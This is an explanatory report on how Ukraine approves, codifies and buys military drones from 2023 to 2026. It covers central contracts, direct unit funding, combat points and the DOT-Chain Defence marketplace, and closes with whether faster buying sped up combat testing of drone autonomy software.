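# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and the reform of drone procurement and certification

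## Who approves a new drone for Ukraine's forces, and how did approval become faster?

The Unmanned Systems Forces are the branch of Ukraine's Armed Forces that fights with drones and other uncrewed vehicles. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered their creation in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion. Ordinary army brigades, the National Guard, the police and the border guards also fly drones, and a young domestic industry supplies them. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the invasion began and more than 500 by March 2026, according to the then defence minister, quoted in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification and accelerates the supply*.

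None of these companies can sell a drone to the army's central buyer until the product has a supply code, which is issued through a procedure Ukrainian officials call codification. In early 2023 codification could take months. The ministry later said it took ten days, and in March 2026 the government removed a condition that had kept some products from entering the procedure.

### Who decides what

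The Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones, have little formal part in approving them. The Defence Procurement Agency's 2025 guide, *How a drone manufacturer supplies their product to the Ukrainian Armed Forces*, lists no separate step for them. Combat units of any branch can try out a drone with its maker, request it, and report their needs up the chain of command. Three bodies higher up make the decisions.

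The General Staff, the military's planning headquarters, sets the minimum technical requirements for each type of equipment and decides how much of it the army needs. StateWatch's *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026), a Ukrainian think tank's comparison of drone-buying procedures, describes the formal process. By the end of the third quarter, the General Staff's logistics directorate lists what the army will need for the next three years. Together with the directorate for defence resources, it then cuts the list to what the budget allows and sorts it into two levels of priority. The chief of the General Staff signs the result and sends it to the Ministry of Defence.

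The ministry holds the budget. A deputy minister approves the final purchase list, and the ministry's Main Directorate for lifecycle support of weapons runs codification.

The Defence Procurement Agency (DPA), a state enterprise under the ministry, receives an extract from the list, looks for suppliers, and signs and pays the contracts. It does not decide what the army needs or whether a drone gets a code. It gained more freedom to choose suppliers in February 2025, when its own collegiate body took over the selection from a coordination staff of officials from the ministry, the General Staff and state enterprises. The coordination staff now only advises. StateWatch put the DPA's 2025 drone budget at 128 billion hryvnias, out of a combined 178 billion for the four biggest state buyers.

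Ukraine's defence ministry has changed leaders often. Denys Shmyhal was minister in October 2025, when he announced a change to the drone-buying rules that ArmyInform reported in *The government simplified the procedure for procuring unmanned systems, electronic warfare equipment* (2025). By March 2026 the minister was Mykhailo Fedorov, who had promoted faster drone approval since 2023 as minister for digital transformation. A government order of 20 July 2026 made Yevhenii Khmara acting head of the ministry, as KP.UA reported in *Хмара став т.в.о Міноборони*. Parliament confirmed him as minister on 19 August with 312 votes, according to РБК-Україна's *З генерала*. He still held the post on 23 November 2026, when he addressed allied parliamentarians, as Mukhina reported in *In his first speech at NATO Parliamentary Assembly, Defense Minister Khmara says* (2026). The military command is a separate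 office, held on 6 December 2026 by commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi, whose air-defence plans Militarnyi covers in *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026).

Artem Romaniukov replaced Arsen Zhumadilov at the DPA. The ministry announced his appointment as acting director on 1 September 2026. He is to run the agency during the competition for a permanent head, according to ForUA's *У Міноборони призначили нового тимчасового керівника Агенції оборонних закупівель* (2026). He previously worked on the public procurement system Prozorro and led the ministry's procurement policy department. The first task that Центр журналистских расследований lists for him in *Артем Романюков назначен врио директора Агентства оборонных закупок* (2026) is to continue moving defence purchases to tenders.

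### From prototype to supply code

Suppose a small company has built a strike drone and states its range as 10 kilometres. The ministry's guide for manufacturers, *Codification of military equipment samples* (July 2026 version), describes what happens next. The company does most of the work before any official starts a review.

The company prepares the design documentation and an operating manual. It writes a test programme, carries out the tests and reports the results. It also drafts technical specifications, the document that fixes the drone's characteristics and the ways of checking them. (These are the maker's own specifications for its own product. The General Staff's technical requirements are a different document, and so are the characteristics that a buyer lists in a tender.)

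The company can seek help with the trials from a combat unit, which tests the drone jointly with the maker, or from Brave1, the government body that supports defence technology developers. Brave1 can give a grant for test samples and then help with testing and paperwork. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also offers free use of a military range under a project named the Iron Testing Ground, as it explained in *An application for the codification of a new model of weapon*.

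The company then applies, online if it wishes, with five documents:

- a letter giving the drone's name, purpose and characteristics
- the test programme and methods
- the test report, with a protocol for every characteristic the company has declared
- the draft technical specifications
- a statement of what design documentation exists

The ministry's lifecycle directorate registers the file and checks that it is complete. A military representative, one of the ministry's quality-control staff who work with manufacturers, reviews the technical documentation. A temporary commission compares the test results with the declared characteristics and recommends for or against approval. A drone that passes these steps gets a NATO Stock Number and a place in the supply catalogue. Permission for use comes with the stock number, since the ministry treats "codified" and "authorized for supply" as a single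 event in its announcements.

The guide gives a shorter path for the specifications of tactical (short-range) drones. The designer writes the specifications, the company's director signs them, and the company enters them in the national register and sends a copy to the directorate. For other weapons, the guide also lists the agreement of a state customer, which the government stopped requiring in March 2026. The guide's general description still includes approval of the draft by the military representative. That step presumably no longer applies to tactical drones, but the guide does not make this clear.

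If the drone flies only 8 kilometres in the check, the company can repair the fault and try again, or it can change the specifications to say 8 kilometres, as long as that still meets the General Staff's minimum. The commission tests whether the drone matches its description, and the maker can choose what to specify above the minimum. Some of the minimums are secret, so companies have to ask the General Staff for them.

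Codification gives a product a stock number, a catalogue entry that armies use to identify an item, order it and eventually write it off. The DPA's guide goes too far in defining codification as proof that a product "meets NATO standards". The ministry lists similar aims for codification in a 2026 addition to its regulatory plan (*Доповнення до Плану діяльності Міністерства оборони України з підготовки проєктів регуляторних актів*): unambiguous identification, no duplicate entries and better control of stocks. The plan provides for a new ministry order on the whole procedure. The existing order dates from 2017.

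### The rules before and after 2023

Under the older procedure, officials studied the paperwork, ran tests, and then researched whether the product was feasible and the forces needed it. No rule set an order or deadline for these steps, and Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities* quotes the ministry as saying that admission "dragged for months".

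In March 2023 the government started a two-year pilot scheme, Resolution No. 256, for buying Ukrainian-made drones. StateWatch credits the pilot with letting private companies scale up to hundreds of thousands of drones a year, since until then no law had set out how the state should buy them. In October 2023 the government also simplified approval. The General Staff would approve technical requirements. Sources differ on what else a drone would need to enter service. Ukrinform reports that it would need both joint testing by several agencies and a study of its characteristics. *Ukrainian government approves ramping up domestic production of electronic warfare systems* (Petrenko, 2023) reports that either a joint test report or an examination of the characteristics would be enough, which would be a much lighter requirement.

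The pilot was about to expire when Resolution No. 1450 of 20 December 2024 moved its rules into Resolution No. 1275, the general wartime regulation on defence purchases. No. 1450 also revised the codification steps for tactical drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*, called the result a permanent procedure. Unlike the pilot, it does not need renewing every year, but it lapses when martial law ends.

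The next change, Resolution No. 176 of 12 February 2025, concerned deliveries. It allowed the state to accept drones without its representatives present if the manufacturer issued a quality certificate for each unit, backed by its own tests. UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment* describes the terms.

On 2 March 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers amended three resolutions. The most important change lets any product get a code, whether or not the state plans to buy it. Previously, a state customer had to confirm a need before the technical evaluation could lead to a code, so a company with a new product had to find an official willing to request something that no unit could yet order through the central system.

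Under the second decision, manufacturers now approve their own specifications and are responsible for the content, and the state uses the document only as a guide in purchasing, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products and accelerates the contracting*. Registration is still compulsory.

Under the third change, the manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for the purchase of tactical drones and electronic warfare equipment, without the standard state quality controls. The ministry presented this as new in March 2026, though for a year the certificate had already been enough for accepting deliveries. The 2026 text seems to go further by lifting the state's quality-assurance procedures as a whole, while the 2025 resolution covered only the acceptance of deliveries.

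The same package let ammunition skip demonstration trials if state representatives had taken part in earlier ones. It also added explosives to the goods the state can buy under simplified rules.

### How many days?

Official statements give the total approval time but don't break it down by step. They put it at "up to several months" before October 2023. Fedorov said the simplified procedure took "only a few days", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023). The ministry later gave a figure of ten days, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)* specifies that this applies if the manufacturer's documents are complete and correct.

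These figures cover different periods. The first drones to clear the new procedure did so by 25 October 2023, only days after the government adopted it, but Fedorov said in the same announcement that the military had already tested them. So the "few days" probably cover the paperwork but not the trials, while the "several months" include long testing and many meetings. The ministry's ten days likewise start when the file is in order, so they exclude the weeks or months a company may spend beforehand on design documents, tests and corrections.

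The March 2026 announcement gives no number of days. That makes some sense, because the confirmation of need came before the ten-day period began. The reform may have saved very little time for a drone that a brigade had already requested, but it may have allowed a product without a sponsor to get a code it would not otherwise have received. Nobody can calculate the average time saved without dates for individual applications before and after the reform. The claim that approval became much faster between early 2023 and 2024 rests on statements by the officials who ran the reform, though it is hard to doubt that approval did become faster.

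### When an approved drone changes

Front-line units constantly ask for modifications, but a modified drone usually does not have to repeat the whole approval process. According to the ministry's guide, officials decide case by case. In the guide's examples, a drone keeps its code if it gets a better camera, a larger battery or a longer range. It counts as a new product and needs a new code if it gets a different frame, more engines or a new purpose.

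Suppose the company extends its drone's range from 10 to 12 kilometres. To keep the code, it must agree a programme of "type tests" with the military representative, who picks the samples. The company runs the tests and draws up a notice of change to the specifications. The representative approves the notice and the test report, and the lifecycle directorate amends its copy of the specifications. The company must also stop making the old version. If a modification makes the drone's characteristics worse, for example because a cheaper part shortens its range, the guide requires the company to treat it as a separate product and codify it in full.

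A single part, such as an antenna, can get its own code or be added to the specifications of a drone that already has one. In July 2026 the guide still listed a finding of "urgent need" as a requirement for a separate code, four months after the government had dropped that requirement. The text may simply not have been updated. Since October 2025, units have been able to buy standard components such as motors and batteries directly, without the full set of papers that suppliers previously had to produce, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*.

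The guide has no rule for software. Under its general test, an update that leaves the declared characteristics unchanged, such as a correction to the control program, should require nothing further. The test is harder to apply to software that lets a drone hold its target after the radio link fails. Such software changes the conditions in which the drone can operate, which is one of the guide's triggers for type tests. But if the maker never declared anything about guidance, there is no declared characteristic to retest. The guide's examples (cameras, batteries, frames, engines) do not resolve this, so a company could read the rule either way.

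### How many models have passed

The ministry publishes counts of approved models, but for periods of different lengths.

| Period | Models | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | slightly more than 280 | Ukrainian drones |
| January–July 2025 | 320 | Drones, almost all Ukrainian |
| January to about 22 July 2026 | 413 | Drones, almost all Ukrainian |
| January–August 2026 | 565 | Ukrainian drones |
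| January–August 2025 | 983 | All weapons and equipment, 86% Ukrainian |
| January–August 2026 | 1,526 | All weapons and equipment, nearly 91% Ukrainian |

The first two figures come from Ukrinform's *Over 40 new unmanned aerial vehicles approved for use by Defense Forces* (2025), the third from Censor.NET's *Ukrainian "Sokils," "Hydras" and "Kruks"* (2026), and the rest from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). Drone approvals averaged about 23 a month in 2024, 46 in the first seven months of 2025, and about 62 by late July 2026. For all weapons, approvals rose 55% from 2025 to 2026.

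Approvals are clearly rising, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Censor.NET reports that the 413 models were over 73% more than in the same period of 2024. That implies nearly 240 models by late July 2024, and only about 40 in the rest of that year if the annual total was a little above 280. Either approvals slowed sharply in late 2024 or the totals in the two announcements were counted differently. It is similarly unclear whether approvals really sped up in the summer of 2026, when the total rose by about 150 in under six weeks, close to double the earlier pace. The August figures include "modernized" models as well as new ones, which may explain part of the jump.

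The monthly rate had already doubled between 2024 and 2025, under the older rule on confirmed need, so the March 2026 reform does not account for the whole increase. The number of manufacturers was also growing throughout, and more applicants would produce more codes even if each application took as long as before. Monthly figures for the first half of 2026 would help separate the two effects, but the published totals do not break the year down by month.

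### What a code permits

A code makes a drone eligible for purchase. The evidence in the file consists largely of the manufacturer's tests of its own claims, and no step requires results from the front. Codification therefore cannot show the truth of the ministry's August claim that all the approved models "meet the requirements of modern high-intensity warfare".

Drones can be used in combat before they are codified. The Air Baby, an interceptor drone made by Strix Air, had been in combat since February 2026 but was codified only in May, according to LB.ua's *Defence Ministry codifies new military technologies, including drone-launched mine system*. It was already tenth in a ranking of drones by interceptions.

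A code does not guarantee an order. The DPA separately checks the company's owners, finances, production capacity and any ties to Russia, Belarus or Iran. Then either the drone must match an item on the purchase list and win on price, quantity and delivery time, or a unit must choose it. Since March 2026, products have been able to get a code even if no one in the state has asked for them, so a code has probably become less likely to lead to a contract. The DPA evidently sees a need to help companies get from a code to a contract. On 30 November 2026 it opened an academy to teach manufacturers how defence purchasing works, and more than 200 companies attended, as Militarnyi reported in *Ukraine Launches Defence Procurement Academy for Weapons Manufacturers* (2026).

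LB.ua's overview of the models codified in May 2026 included the UB82D, a small strike drone with a built-in 82 mm mine. At the time, units could already buy it directly, but it was not yet on DOT-Chain Defence or Brave1 Market, the online marketplaces where they can choose equipment for themselves.

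## How does a combat unit get the drones it wants?

Once a drone has its supply code, someone still has to order and pay for it. In late 2026 a Ukrainian brigade could get a drone in four main ways. The DPA could buy it centrally and send it to the brigade. The brigade could choose it on DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where the DPA pays. The brigade could sign its own contract with money from the state. Or it could use combat points, which units earn for confirmed hits on Russian targets and exchange for equipment on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of Ukrainian defence products.

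| | Central DPA contract | DOT-Chain Defence | Direct purchasing | Combat points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | The General Staff | The unit | The unit | The unit |
| Who signs the contract | The DPA | The DPA | The unit | The DPA |
| Who pays | The DPA | The DPA, within the unit's budget | The unit, from state money | The DPA, against the unit's points |
| Delivery time | Often months | 8 days from stock, a month and a half for pre-orders | Depends on the contract | Depends on the order |
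| Who checks the goods | The maker certifies them; the recipient and the DPA sign for them | The maker certifies them; the unit and the DPA sign for them | The unit, as the buyer | As on DOT-Chain Defence |

### Central contracts

The DPA's paperwork should be quick. StateWatch lists the deadlines: three working days to analyse the offers, one more for the agency's collegiate body to decide, and one for the ministry's quality-control directorate to approve the draft contract. Supplier checks come between these steps and have no deadline. Most of the waiting therefore probably happens in planning and production. In Censor.NET's *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine's drone industry* (2025), the drone maker DEVIRO recalled waits of seven, eight and even ten months. The DPA implied a shorter norm in *1,000 drones delivered to the frontline in less than two weeks* (2025),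 where it called the marketplace more than four times faster than the standard procedure. That would mean the standard procedure takes about two months.

Units also complained that they were sent the wrong drones. *Ukraine produces a lot of drones, but there are still not enough*, Kobernyk's July 2025 interview with Arsen Zhumadilov, then head of the DPA, cites a battalion commander who told the news site Babel that his soldiers had to rework almost every drone the state sent them. Some of the drones used radio frequencies on which they could no longer fly in that unit's area. Zhumadilov pointed to the General Staff's list, which the DPA has to follow.

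### Buying with the unit's own money

The government decision of December 2024 made the drone-buying rules permanent. It also let commanders buy drones and short-range electronic warfare equipment without approval from the General Staff or any other higher authority, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Commanders can also join framework agreements that the DPA has already concluded, so they don't have to negotiate a price themselves.

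The money started to arrive the same month. Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the president's office, says in Ukrinform's *How decentralized procurement in AFU changing war game* that a brigade receives UAH 27 million a month, a regiment 14–16 million and a separate battalion 5–6 million, depending on how heavy the fighting is. His office based the brigade figure on a survey of how many drones brigades typically used. Artillery brigades later began receiving 5 million each. Units can spend the money on Mavics (Chinese-made reconnaissance quadcopters), FPV drones, bombers, jammers and ground robots. The total came to nearly UAH 13 billion in the first half-year.

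In the summer of 2025 the state changed the formula to UAH 7 million for each battalion in frontline combat, and the ministry distributed UAH 4.3 billion under it, according to its notice *Combat brigades allocated UAH 4.3 billion in direct funding for procurement*. If the new sums are monthly like the old ones, a brigade with four battalions at the front gets about what it had before, and one with six gets about 50% more. The President had the scheme extended to pickup trucks, including used ones, and quad bikes. Since 1 January 2026 units have also been able to pay for drone components from the budget's general fund, a change the ministry announced in *Military units will be authorized to procure drone components*.

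The wartime Resolution No. 1275 lets a buyer skip the tender procedures in the procurement laws and put one authorised person, or a panel of at least three, in charge of the purchase. On state contracts with Ukrainian drone makers, the maker's profit may not exceed 25%, and the two sides may raise an agreed price by up to 20%, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Cabinet allows to increase order price by 20% in concluded state contracts*. Mezha's *The government allowed changes to the specifications and price of drones* explains that they can do this only once, and only for a technical reason. If a unit has agreed to pay UAH 40,000 per drone and then needs a different radio frequency, the maker can charge for the change, but the new price cannot exceed UAH 48,000. StateWatch counts military units among the state customers for drones, so these limits should apply to them as well as to the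 DPA. The limits do not cover a Mavic, because its maker is foreign.

Units then have to account for what they bought. A procurement manual for military units by the lawyer Попик (2024) has a section on reporting contracts signed under Resolution No. 1275. Such reports appear on Prozorro, where military unit A1405 posted one in December 2025 for a purchase of drone parts. Under additional police rules, the police assault brigade Liut must get the technical characteristics approved by the police aviation department before buying. The department has ten working days to answer, and the brigade then reports every quarter on what it bought for itself.

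Palisa credits direct funding with better results at the front, citing 40% more strikes by the armed forces in March 2025 than in November 2024. He concedes that many factors affect this number. It is weak evidence for the scheme because drone supply from every source was changing over those months, and the figure covers the whole armed forces, with no comparison group of units that went without the money.

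### Combat points

The points programme is officially called the Army of Drones Bonus, and soldiers call the points "e-points". A unit uploads proof of a hit to Delta, the military's battlefield management system. Once the hit is verified, the unit gets points to spend in a special section of Brave1 Market. In October 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and an infantryman 6, according to Censor.NET. Units can also earn points for carrying out combat missions, according to a later Censor.NET report, *Drone Line units to order UAVs through DOT-Chain Defence weapons marketplace*.

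The State Special Communications Service, a government agency that also buys drones, ran the purchases until August 2025, when the DPA and Brave1 took over. The DPA now signs the contracts, and every order passes into DOT-Chain Defence, where the unit, the maker and the DPA handle the delivery and the documents. The two marketplaces therefore share most of their process and differ mainly in what a unit spends and what it can buy.

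That second difference matters for new products because DOT-Chain Defence sells only codified equipment. With points, a unit can also order small FPV drones that have no supply code yet, according to *Як виробникам доєднатись до маркетплейсу зброї DOT-Chain Defence*, a guide for makers by the DPA (Агенція оборонних закупівель). The maker has to offer other evidence, such as a positive report from joint trials. Brave1 Market's catalogue is also much larger. Kryzhanivska's *Drone Marketplace* (2026) reports that it listed 7,087 products from 955 companies in November 2026, including components and software. Authorised staff in units from battalion level up can order with points. Charities and local administrations can browse the catalogue and contact suppliers, but must pay in the ordinary way.

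A unit has trouble planning around points because its balance depends on last month's fighting. Commanders also told Kobernyk's outlet in 2025 that deliveries were late and that the drones most in demand were unavailable. The DPA has since taken over, but in September 2026 the ministry confirmed delays in paying the programme's suppliers, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026).

### One order on DOT-Chain Defence

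The 25th Brigade's first purchase was 100 fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a thin cable and so are immune to radio jamming. An officer there said the drones arrived in ten days.

The brigade first names the people who may order, receive and sign for goods, and the DPA trains them. After logging in, they see the brigade's budget and a catalogue of drones with prices, frequencies, cameras and other details. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A quick guide for military personnel on ordering drones* describes the next steps. The buyer puts drones in a cart, and the system warns the buyer if they cost more than the brigade has left. Goods in stock should ship within seven days of the DPA committing the money. For anything else, the buyer places a pre-order and the maker replies with a date. The brigade confirms the order if it can wait that long.

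The prices have already been checked by this point. To get listed, a maker must submit its price calculation with an expert opinion or a valuation report no more than six months old. It also signs a contract with the DPA that commits no money at first.

The brigade's buyer confirms the order with an electronic signature. The DPA and the maker then sign a supplementary agreement for those 100 drones, and the delivery period starts. The maker sends the drones straight to a place agreed with the brigade. It issues an electronic invoice, which the brigade signs on receipt, and the brigade may then fly the drones. The maker draws up an acceptance certificate, and once the maker, the brigade and the DPA have signed it, the DPA pays. The DPA pays no advances, so a company that keeps drones in stock carries the risk that nobody will order them.

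Quality control relies largely on the maker's certificates. According to the DPA's guide for companies, the ministry's military representatives were to stop work on 1 January 2026, but they still had tasks in codification that July.

The DPA fines companies that deliver drones late. Zhumadilov said in LB.ua's *Marketplace or tender?* (2026), an interview published in June, that it did so "quite often", although the delays were isolated and most companies paid. After a complaint about poor service, DPA staff call the maker and ask it to do better, but they do not suspend its orders. No company had been removed from the marketplace for a breach by the time of the interview.

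### Ratings and the drone builder

Since 9 October 2025, soldiers have also been able to rate each drone their brigade bought from 1 to 5 and comment on its build quality, ease of use and resistance to jamming. At first only the military could see the ratings, but manufacturers were to get access later.

A separate ranking run by the ministry affects a company's sales more. Since March 2026, the General Staff has been able to put only ranked drones on its central order list. To be ranked, a drone needs orders on DOT-Chain Defence and Brave1 Market and good results in Mission Control, a system that records drone missions. This gives units some influence over central purchases, because their own orders help determine which drones the General Staff may order. But the ranking also favours companies that are already big, because they have the most marketplace orders and recorded missions. They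 rank well and then receive the central orders too. Zhumadilov acknowledged this and gave it as one reason for holding tenders outside the ranking.

Since the "drone builder" appeared in July 2026, a unit ordering a strike drone can choose among the versions of its parts that each maker can offer, including the frame, motor, propellers, camera, control receiver, video transmitter, antenna and battery. Компьютерное Обозрение's *На DOT-Chain Defence запрацював «конструктор дронів»* (2026) explains that units often rebuild drones in their own workshops to suit the terrain and local jamming, and the builder lets the factory do that work. Since a new frame normally requires a new supply code, makers can presumably offer only frames that the ministry has already approved.

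### From 12 brigades to more than 500 units

The ministry gave the DPA UAH 1 billion for the pilot in July 2025. The launch notice, *One billion UAH for the purchase of FPV drones* (2025), named ten brigades as the first users, and twelve were taking part when the first orders came in on 31 July. Censor.NET later put the pilot budget at UAH 600 million, or 50 million per brigade. In October 2025 the ministry was opening the marketplace to 130 brigades, with another UAH 1.5 billion for the General Staff to divide among them.

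The Drone Line, a group of elite drone units mostly from the Unmanned Systems Forces, had been buying directly from manufacturers and with combat points. It got a separate marketplace budget only in 2026, and ordered UAH 184.8 million worth of equipment in less than two weeks.

| Date | Users | Delivered since launch | Value (UAH) | Average per item (UAH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2025 | 12 brigades | 5,600 drones | 216 million | 38,600 |
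| Mid-August 2026 | 486 units | 1.2 million items | 69.2 billion | 57,700 |
| 21 October 2026 | over 500 units | 1.4 million items | 95 billion | 67,900 |
| November 2026 | over 500 units | 1.5 million items | 100 billion | 66,700 |

The first row comes from the DPA's *DOT-Chain Defence Delivers 5,600 Drones Worth UAH 216 Million in First Month* (2025). The August deliveries come from Центр журналистских расследований's *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence* (2026), and the number of units for that month comes from InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). The October figures come from РБК-Україна's *Тактичні ракети, літаки та 5 000 пікапів* (2026). The November figures come from h.ua, except the number of users, which comes from Kryzhanivska. The averages come from dividing rounded totals.

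The average cost rose by almost three quarters, but the range of goods also changed, so the rise does not show that individual drones became more expensive. In the first month the marketplace sold FPV drones and a few bombers. By autumn 2026 it also sold reconnaissance drones, interceptors, longer-range strike drones, ground robots, jammers and munitions. A ground robot can cost many times as much as an FPV drone, while a munition may cost less. LB.ua reported in October 2026 that drones made up 84% of orders, but those drones are now much more varied. The newest purchases seem to be the most expensive. Between August and November the marketplace delivered about 300,000 items for about UAH 31 billion, or roughly UAH 100,000 each. Because the counts are so rounded, the true average could be anywhere from about UAH 77,000 to 154,000. Only prices for the same model at different dates would show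 whether units are paying more for it.

Delivery times improved slightly. The DPA reported an average of just under two weeks in the first month, the ministry reported ten days in October 2025 and nine in August 2026, and the DPA reported eight in October 2026. Part of the improvement may come from measuring a shorter period, because the eight days run from order to shipment, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Кожен п’ятий безпілотник постачається через DOT-Chain Defence* (2026), while the first month's fastest times ran to arrival at the front. The eight-day average also covers only goods already in stock. Pre-orders took a month and a half on average, which is a fairer comparison with a central contract, under which the maker also has to build the drones first.

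### Why the marketplace did not reach 70%

In late 2025 First Deputy Minister Ivan Havryliuk announced that 70% of drone purchases would go through the DOT-Chain Defence marketplace in 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk*. But in October 2026 the DPA said that, since the marketplace opened, it had bought one in five of its drones there.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The 70% figure was for 2026 alone, and Zhumadilov later said that it had applied only to FPV drones. The one-in-five figure covers all drone types and includes the small 2025 pilot, so the share for 2026 alone may be higher. It also excludes drones that other agencies and the units themselves bought. There is still a real gap, because Zhumadilov said in June 2026 that central orders still predominated, which puts the marketplace's share below half.

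The main reason is that the ministry dropped the 70% target, which was the previous minister's plan. Mykhailo Fedorov's team, which took over in early 2026, reviewed the plan and decided to keep funding the marketplace at about the same level as at the start of the year, and to buy the rest through the ranking or tenders.

Zhumadilov cited price as the reason for not going further. Units tend to stay with a manufacturer they like, so companies compete on brand and have little reason to charge less. He thought everything except a reserve for the military command and the minister could move to the marketplace, but only after units began switching suppliers more freely. There is a good case for this caution. A brigade with a fixed budget has a reason to look for cheaper drones, but it also has good reasons to keep a model its pilots know, and retraining them takes time.

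Money limited how many drones the state could buy in 2025. Ukrainian companies could make about 10 million that year, but the state could afford only 4 to 4.5 million, according to LB.ua's *Arsen Zhumadilov* (2025). A bigger share for the marketplace would therefore have meant fewer drones for the General Staff to distribute.

Central buying was also growing quickly, which held down the marketplace's share. РБК-Україна reported in October 2026 that the DPA had contracted 300% more non-FPV drones that year than in the whole of 2025. Contracts for FPV drones rose 54%. FPV drones are the cheap, mass-produced part of the supply, so growth in the total number of drones was probably much closer to 54%. Deliveries of FPV drones rose faster than contracts, to almost 3.7 times the 2025 level, perhaps because many of the drones delivered in 2026 had been contracted the year before.

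## Did faster buying speed up the combat testing of autonomy software?

In April 2026 the Ukrainian government allowed the Ministry of Defence to buy new weapons for trials at the front. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat*, Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said slow procedures had left some products out of date before central buying began, and soldiers would now get new ones sooner. Her argument should apply especially to autonomy software, which does part of the pilot's flying, tracking or coordination, because developers can change software faster than a frame or a motor.

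The published dates only partly support the idea that faster buying sped up combat testing. Soldiers were using the best-documented products in combat months before the ministry approved them or the marketplace sold them. Faster buying probably helped those products spread afterwards.

### What the software does and what the operator decides

Ukrainian companies are working on three main types of autonomy software: target acquisition, navigation and the control of several drones at once, according to Militarnyi's *Drone swarm technology is being developed in Ukraine*.

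On FPV drones, the first type is mostly terminal guidance, which steers the drone during the last part of its flight, where jamming is worst. One example is TFL-1, a module from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law. After the operator finds a target and commits to the strike, the drone follows the target even if the radio link fails. DroneXL (2026) reports that on the Kolibri drone the module works from up to 1,000 metres away, against vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. A year earlier, the company gave the distance as 500 metres.

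Navigation software gets a drone to the right area when jamming blocks satellite signals. A person still chooses the destination and the target.

Coordination software leaves fewer decisions to the operator. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets several drones plan an attack together. According to The Decoder, the operator marks an area, and the drones determine which of them will strike and when. In Militarnyi's older description, the operator chose a target and authorised its destruction, whereas an operator who approves an area has not approved each strike inside it.

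### Where the reforms save time

Suppose a company adds target tracking to its FPV drone. The ministry approves the drone, a brigade buys 50, and the crews find that the software loses track of vehicles against snow. The company fixes the fault and the brigade orders more.

Approval may be the slow part, despite the ministry's ten-day figure. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said officials are much stricter with autonomy than with ordinary FPV drones. In Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products*, he described long preparation, more than a week of range tests and a lot of paperwork.

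The reforms save the most time on first orders and reorders, because a brigade can pick the version it wants on DOT-Chain Defence and get it from stock in about eight days. But the DPA still buys most of its drones through central contracts, and a brigade supplied that way cannot insist on a corrected version.

Buying rules make almost no difference to how faults in the software are found and fixed. Crews find faults by flying, and the developer needs engineers and data to fix them. If the brigade can load the fix onto drones it already has, it doesn't need to buy anything.

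A different reform, Resolution No. 310, may help with the data. The government adopted it in March 2026 to let companies train and test AI models on the ministry's labelled photos and videos without copying them. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, and the ministry has 30 days to review each application, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026) by the law firm Asters.

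The best test of the claim would be to compare how long developers took to deliver a fix after a crew reported a fault, for the same product, before and after the marketplace opened in July 2025. Developers tend to publish mission totals and the multiple by which success rates rose, neither of which measures how quickly they deliver fixes.

### Four products and their dates

| Product | Combat use | Approval | Who pays | Published results |
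|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (terminal guidance) | Since March 2025 | Announced in September 2025 | Ukrainian state buyers can; date of first purchase not reported | "2 to 4 times" more effective, according to the makers; no sample given |
| Skynode (terminal guidance) | Before the 2025 Pentagon contract | Not reported | The US and German governments | Numbers delivered, no hit rate |
| Swarmer (coordination) | Since April 2024 | Not reported | Mainly drone makers, who license it | Over 82,000 missions, by the company's count |
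| ZIRKA (interceptor that detects targets) | Tests finished in autumn 2025 | May 2026 | Units, with state money or combat points | In the top ten interceptors in June 2026, according to the maker |

Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Brigade, said his pilots had used the TFL-1 module since March 2025 and that it "really works", but he gave no hit rate. The quotation comes from a company press release, which dev.ua's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup The Fourth Law announced the first round of funding* reported in July 2025. The release described the products as already codified, but Azhnyuk did not announce the codification until September. Mezha names the National Defence University as the body that certified the joint tests, while dev.ua's *Autonomous FPV drone "Lupynis-10-TFL-1" of Yaroslav Azhnyuk's startup received NATO codification* names the National Guard.

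If the September date is right, the module was used in combat about six months before it received a code. DOT-Chain Defence cannot explain the first use because it did not exist in March 2025. Direct funding could, since it had begun in December 2024, but Shevchuk did not say who paid for the drones.

The module seems to have spread quickly once it had a code. On 15 September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of its 10-inch FPV drone with TFL-1 as standard, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. RBC-Ukraine reported that by November about 20 brigades were using the module, which cost $50–100. This is the best evidence for the reforms, though it is not very strong. The July press release had already claimed dozens of units as users and more than a dozen large manufacturers as partners, so much of the spread may have come before approval. Azhnyuk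 also expected most frontline drones to have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. No published count shows how accurate his forecast was.

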